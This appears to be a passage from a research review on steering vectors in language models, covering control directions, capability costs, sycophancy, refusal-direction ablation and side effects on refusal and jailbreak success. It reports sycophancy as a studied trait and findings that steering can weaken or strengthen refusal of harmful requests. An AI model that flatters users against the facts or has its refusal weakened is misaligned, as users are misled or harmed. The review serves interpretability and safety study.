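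Random edits can do harm. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B while it judged text, then replaced every steering vector with a random one of the same length. The real vectors raised the model's judgment measure, but the random ones lowered it in all 20 runs that crossed from one kind of task to another. The paper interprets this drop as damage to the model's judgment.

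The random-vector control has to match the trait steering in size. When Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B 16 factual claims while steering it with a random vector, the model produced only repetitive non-answers. But they had carried over a coefficient of 2,000 from their Gemma settings, ten times the coefficient they used for the role directions on Qwen. Subtracting the damage from that control would have made any trait direction look harmless.

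### A control for ablation

One experiment does compare the capability loss from ablating a meaningful direction with the loss from ablating a random one. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) studies whether models can detect when an attacker wrote the start of their answer. As a side check, it ablated a refusal direction and a random direction in each of six models and tested the model on 1,000 MMLU questions each time. The table gives each model's normal accuracy in percent, then the change in percentage points after each ablation.

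| Model | Accuracy with no edit | Change, refusal direction ablated | Change, random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Only Qwen3-32B shows a possible loss specific to ablating the refusal direction, with a gap of 2.2 points on MMLU between the two ablations. If the two ablations differ on 10% of the questions, the margin of error is about 2 points, so one gap of this size among six models is weak evidence. MMLU is also the measure least likely to show damage.

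The random ablation is also a flawed control because it is a much smaller edit than the real ablation. Ablation moves a token's activation by the size of its component along the ablated direction. For an activation of length 40 with 4,096 entries, the typical component along a random direction is about 40/√4,096, or 0.6, while a token that shows the trait might have a component of 4 along the trait direction. A fairer control would move each activation in a random direction by the same distance as the real ablation. The mismatch matters little for these results because neither ablation did clear harm, but it would matter a great deal if ablating a trait direction had lowered accuracy.

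### What the controls for additive steering measured

Raj ran the largest set of controls, testing 20 random directions of the same length, 20 label-shuffled ones and 20 matched by disruption at each of the 109 frozen settings. To match disruption, Raj tuned each random direction's coefficient on 48 unrelated prompts.

The learned directions changed behavior by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the range of the four models' average gains for each control, and the number of settings at which the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

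| Control | Average gain | Settings where the learned direction was clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Same disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* ran similar tests on OLMo-3 7B, using random and label-shuffled vectors as controls for four traits at five points in training. The real vectors changed the trait score three to ten times as much as the controls did. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that random directions caused no systematic change in the two rates it tracked, but this result comes from a single run.

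These results support the specificity of the steering effect, but none of them measure how much the controls reduce capability or coherence. Raj reports the controls' effect on behavior but not on MMLU or GSM8K. The OLMo-3 study predicts that its random vectors will cause "a small coherence cost" but reports only their trait scores. A reader therefore can't subtract the losses caused by a control from the losses caused by trait steering in either study.

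### Sycophancy falls under random edits too

Real effects can average out to near zero. Raj counts a change as a gain if it goes in the intended direction, then pools the settings that steer a behavior up with those that steer it down. If every random edit made a model slightly less sycophantic, that change would count as a gain when steering sycophancy down and a loss when steering it up, and the two would largely cancel.

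Other results suggest that something like this happens. On Qwen 3 32B, Kelkar and colleagues found that random vectors lowered the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by 1.10 on average, though the effect varied widely between vectors. The purpose-built sycophancy direction lowered them by 1.97 at the same coefficient. On Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors lowered them by 0.22 and the purpose-built direction by 0.88, so the purpose-built direction stood out more clearly. In the OLMo-3 study, the control vectors lowered judged sycophancy in eight of ten cases.

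*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a preregistered audit of steering controls, also found that random directions had, on average, 26.5% of the anti-sycophancy direction's effect on Qwen3-14B. It tested 320 random directions, each matched to the anti-sycophancy direction by how much it disturbed unrelated predictions.

So at least in Qwen models, part of the drop in sycophancy after steering may come from disturbing the model. A study that reports only the drop would attribute all of it to the trait direction.

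### Matching by disruption fixes part of the cost in advance

Controls matched by disruption work well for testing whether steering affects a trait, because they rule out the possibility that the trait changed only because the whole output did. But they are a poor test of cost, because the researcher makes the disruption equal beforehand, so finding it equal afterwards is uninformative. Accuracy could still differ between the trait edit and its control, but neither Raj nor *SteerCheck* compares it.

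The coefficients needed for the match are more informative. For small edits, Luo, Liang and Xuan give this approximation:

disruption ≈ ½ × c² × vᵀFv

Here c is the coefficient and v is the direction, scaled to length one. The matrix F describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to movement in each direction. Suppose the trait direction reaches the target disruption at a coefficient of 6 and a typical random direction reaches it at 12. Disruption grows with the square of the coefficient, so at the same coefficient the trait direction would disturb unrelated predictions about four times as much. That would be evidence that size alone does not explain the harm.

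Both studies had to find these coefficients to run their controls, so comparing them would take no new experiments. The comparison would not replace a capability test, because predictions can change without getting worse.

### Shuffled labels leave much of the direction in place

A label-shuffled direction is an imperfect control for the trait direction. It comes from the same examples by the same method and is meant to lack only the trait, but Luo, Liang and Xuan show that it often keeps a good part of the trait direction.

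Suppose every pair of examples gives nearly the same difference d. Swapping labels at random turns some of these differences into −d, so most of them cancel in the average. The short vector that remains still lies along the same line, so rescaling it to full length gives a vector close to the original direction or its opposite.

How far this happens depends on how well the pairs agree:

A = (typical component of a pair's difference along the mean direction) / (typical length of a pair's difference)

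A is also roughly the standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled directions and the real one. For the anti-sycophancy direction on Qwen3-14B, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. For ordinary random directions, the standard deviation was 0.014. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. Four of the 320 had a stronger effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Using more pairs would not make the shuffled directions less similar to the real one, because the number of pairs cancels out of the formula.

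This probably helps explain why Raj's learned directions beat the shuffled controls at fewer settings than the others, even though the shuffled controls had an average effect close to zero. Some shuffled directions point forwards and some backwards, so their effects cancel when averaged.

Damage from steering does not reliably cancel out, because an edit in any direction can harm the model. A shuffled direction may also keep any topic or style that the original direction picked up. So even if it reduces accuracy as much as the trait direction does, the trait direction may still carry other content. Ordinary random directions are a better baseline for measuring damage, and results from a shuffled control should include its cosine similarities.

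### Refusal changed when the benchmarks did not

The most striking evidence that a trait direction contains more than the trait comes from measures other than capability. In their audit of preventative steering, Tang and colleagues added a hallucination direction while fine-tuning three models on examples of hallucination. They then measured the share of harmful requests from HarmBench that succeeded. The table compares training without the direction and with it at a coefficient of 3.

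| Model | Successful harmful requests | Hallucination score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The direction affected refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal had occurred by a coefficient of 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Since MMLU and coherence barely changed, someone who measured only hallucination, capability and coherence would have missed steering's largest effect.

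These models came out refusing more, and the weights learn to compensate for the added vector, so the hallucination vector probably contained something that favors compliance. But hallucination data also seems to weaken refusal by itself, since without steering, HarmBench requests succeeded against Llama 61% of the time after training on hallucination data and only 8% after training on sycophancy data. The vector may have supplied the compliance that the data would otherwise have taught, in which case it still contains something related to compliance.

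The audit has no random-vector control and only one run per setting. The vector could have protected refusal simply by stopping the models from learning, but this is unlikely because the models still learned to hallucinate almost fully.

Sycophancy directions had smaller effects, and the results differed between safety tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench success was unchanged at 48%, but compliance on XSTest, a different set of unsafe prompts, rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while XSTest compliance fell by about 2 points.

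More refusal of harmful requests is usually welcome, so a steering direction can include content besides the trait without causing a cost. Refusing harmless requests as well would be a cost, but Tang and colleagues didn't test for that. Steering can also cause unwelcome changes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that inference-time steering made jailbreaks more successful, while accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test typically changed by less than 5%.

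### When the user is right

If a sycophancy direction contains a general tendency to agree, subtracting it will also make the model contradict users who are right.

An earlier abstract by Kelkar and colleagues reported that steering toward doubting roles such as Skeptic and Judge reduced sycophancy and kept the model accurate when the user was correct, while steering with the purpose-built sycophancy direction did not. If this had held up, it would have been good evidence that the purpose-built direction carried unwanted content that the role directions lacked.

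The revised paper no longer supports the claim that the purpose-built direction has mixed content, because the difference in accuracy behind that claim came from the scoring. Kelkar and colleagues first scored the 16 factual claims by searching for keywords, which gave the purpose-built direction 9 correct answers, Skeptic 13 and Judge 14. The search counted an explicit agreement that 2+2=4 as hedging, and some correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained the words "As an AI". When an AI reviewer instead graded whether each answer contained the right fact, all three directions and the unsteered model scored 16 out of 16. This regrading is also imperfect, because the reviewer knew which direction had produced each answer and many of the saved answers were cut off.

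Luo, Liang and Xuan tested the same worry more systematically. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy and scored the answers both by the model's preference between complete answers and by the probability it assigned to the correct continuation.

Steering helped in all four combinations of model and score when the user was wrong. When the user was right, it caused a meaningful loss in every combination except Qwen's preference between answers. Those three losses are consistent with a direction that partly means "oppose the user".

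The unwanted opposition appeared in the models' probabilities, but human raters did not find the written answers less correct. On DeepSeek, steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17.2 points when the user was wrong and by 3.1 points when the user was right. On Qwen, it barely changed the rate. With 64 facts, the DeepSeek result is still consistent with a loss of about 6 points when the user is right.

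### One trait direction acting on other behaviors

If trait directions contain parts of one another, steering one behavior should change others. Raj tested this by steering each of the seven behaviors and measuring the other six, at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Every edit was 20% of the typical activation norm.

The cosine between two directions gave some indication of whether steering along one would raise or lower the other behavior (rank correlation 0.290), but almost none of how large the change would be (0.042 when signs were ignored). Depth mattered more, with an average change in another behavior of 0.036 at about 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths.

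A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction is poor evidence that steering with a vector will leave refusal unchanged. Tang and colleagues found the change in refusal only because they measured it. Even perfect directions would produce some transfer between traits whose behaviors overlap. For example, a model that resists shutdown will tend to score low on accepting correction.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B toward two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 traits. For some pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower, out of 100, than when the model was steered toward each alone. This never happened when the model already showed one of the two traits by default. The interference could come from content that the two vectors share. But adding two vectors also makes a larger edit, and the vectors weren't scaled to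 a common length, so size could explain at least some of the drops.

Improvements in unrelated measures are better evidence than declines that the trait direction is not clean, because general damage to the model would not explain them. Yang and colleagues found that some side-effect measures improved under weak steering, and they suggest that the concepts are entangled in the model. A small improvement could still be chance.

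### Several directions for the same trait

More than one malice direction can work well. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* built three "evil" directions for the untuned OLMo-3 model, one each from character descriptions, dialogue and narration. The cosines between them were all below 0.5, yet each direction made the model more evil on all three kinds of text.

| Source of the direction | Rise in evil score | Coherence when steered |
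|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Dialogue | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Narration | 12.2 | 71.6 |
| All three | 12.4 | 64.4 |

The directions from descriptions and from narration were added at the same relative strength and raised the trait almost equally, and a second judge model also scored them about the same. Yet coherence was more than 15 points lower with the direction from descriptions. Neither the size of the edit nor the change in the trait can explain that gap, so the direction from descriptions probably contains something that harms coherence and isn't needed to produce evil text.

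This is better evidence for the argument from costs than any loss measured on a single direction. But it comes from adding a trait to a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant, with continuations of at most 64 tokens, so the gap may differ when a researcher removes malice from a chat model. The directions also brought out somewhat different kinds of evil; sadism, for example, was rare with the direction from dialogue.

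Other studies also found that trait directions are not unique. In Kelkar and colleagues' tests on Qwen, directions for doubting roles reduced the log-odds of sycophancy 98% as much, on average, as the purpose-built direction did, although their cosines with it were about 0.11 or less. In *SteerCheck*, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real direction had 73% of its effect at the same disruption. The sign still mattered, since reversing the real direction changed its effect from +4.23 to −3.90.

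### The non-identifiability proof

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why behavior can't single out one vector. For a small edit, they approximate the model's output scores as a straight-line function of the steering vector v:

output ≈ unsteered output + α × J × v

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each entry of the activation changes. Some directions may have no effect on any output, so that J × v₀ = 0. These directions make up the null space of J. Adding one of them to v gives:

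J × (v + v₀) = J × v + J × v₀ = J × v

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore produce the same output, as do v + 2v₀, v + 3v₀ and so on. Infinitely many vectors are thus indistinguishable from v.

Suppose activations have three entries and the model's outputs depend only on the first two. Steering with (1, 0, 0) then has the same effect on the outputs as steering with (1, 0, 5), although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only about 0.2. Testing the model's answers therefore cannot show which vector is the trait direction.

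The proof holds only under the straight-line approximation, and only if the null space of J contains more than the zero vector. Language models have far more output scores than activation entries, so such a null space isn't guaranteed. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have very little effect in practice, which is a weaker claim than having no effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be in the null space of J for every prompt to remain undetectable across all of them.

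If v₀ really has no effect on any output, adding it can't lower accuracy or coherence, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on both, as well as on the trait. The proof therefore can't explain why steering along one direction lowers accuracy or coherence more than steering along another, and it gives no reason to dismiss a measured loss. It does imply that a vector that causes no loss may still be impure, since it could contain any amount of v₀ without changing the outputs.

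Two steering vectors can change the trait equally but harm capability and coherence by different amounts, because they change other outputs differently. Such vectors are easy to find in principle. For small edits, requiring a certain change in the trait score puts only one condition on a vector with thousands of entries, so there are many vectors among which to look for a less harmful one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments seem to involve this looser kind. When they added random directions perpendicular to v, trait scores barely changed. In a separate test, they added perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the output scores directly. For formality on Qwen2.5-3B, steering with v moved the output scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. The outputs clearly changed, so capability may have changed too, but they didn't measure it.

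They point out that these additions moved the outputs 27% to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector did. Geometry explains much of this difference. Replacing v with an unrelated vector of the same length moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding a perpendicular one, so we would expect a 29% reduction even if the model were as sensitive to perpendicular directions as to any others. The reductions on Qwen were 27% to 33%. Those on Llama were mostly larger, so Llama may partly ignore some of the added directions.

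### Costs that belong to the trait

Subtracting a trait's direction may harm a useful ability that depends on the trait, even if the direction represents nothing else. Hallucination is the clearest candidate, since subtracting its direction in the new-facts experiment also suppressed facts the model had just learned. If the same tendency to state poorly supported things produces both hallucinations and recall of new facts, the direction is clean, and the loss comes from removing the trait itself.

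The result on refusal may have a similar explanation. Making up an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering where a more cautious model would decline, so a direction for willingness to answer would affect both. Whether refusal then counts as separate from the trait depends on how broadly the researcher defines hallucination.

Building several directions from different kinds of examples would help to separate these cases. If one of them suppressed hallucination equally well and preserved the new facts, the loss would be due to flaws in the other directions. If steering with any of the directions removed the facts, and random edits of the same length didn't, a real dependence would be more likely. An answer of "I don't know" in place of a learned fact would fit a loss of willingness to answer, whereas garbled text would point to general damage.

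If the lost performance really depended on the trait, better contrast prompts wouldn't restore it. The developer would have to accept the loss, steer only when the trait is causing harm, or retrain the model.

### From cost pattern to conclusion

Each row assumes that the differences are larger than the measurement error.

| Pattern of costs | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Capability falls, but nobody tested a control direction | None about the direction's content |
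| Random edits of the same size cost as much as the trait direction | The size of the edit is enough to explain the loss |
| The trait direction costs more than nearly all random edits of the same size | The direction affects something the model uses, which may be other content or the trait itself |
| Another direction changes the trait equally, at the same size, and costs less | The costlier direction probably carries harmful content that the trait doesn't need |
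| Directions from varied examples all harm the same ability, and random ones don't | The ability may depend on the trait, unless the directions share a fault |
| The loss disappears when the same direction is applied to fewer tokens | The rule for applying the edit caused the loss, so it is weak evidence about content |
| A sycophancy direction also lowers accuracy when the user is right | The direction partly opposes the user, whatever the facts |
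| Capability holds, but refusal or another behavior changes | The direction has effects beyond the trait that capability tests miss |
| No test finds a loss | The direction is usable at that operating point, but it may not be unique or free of other content |
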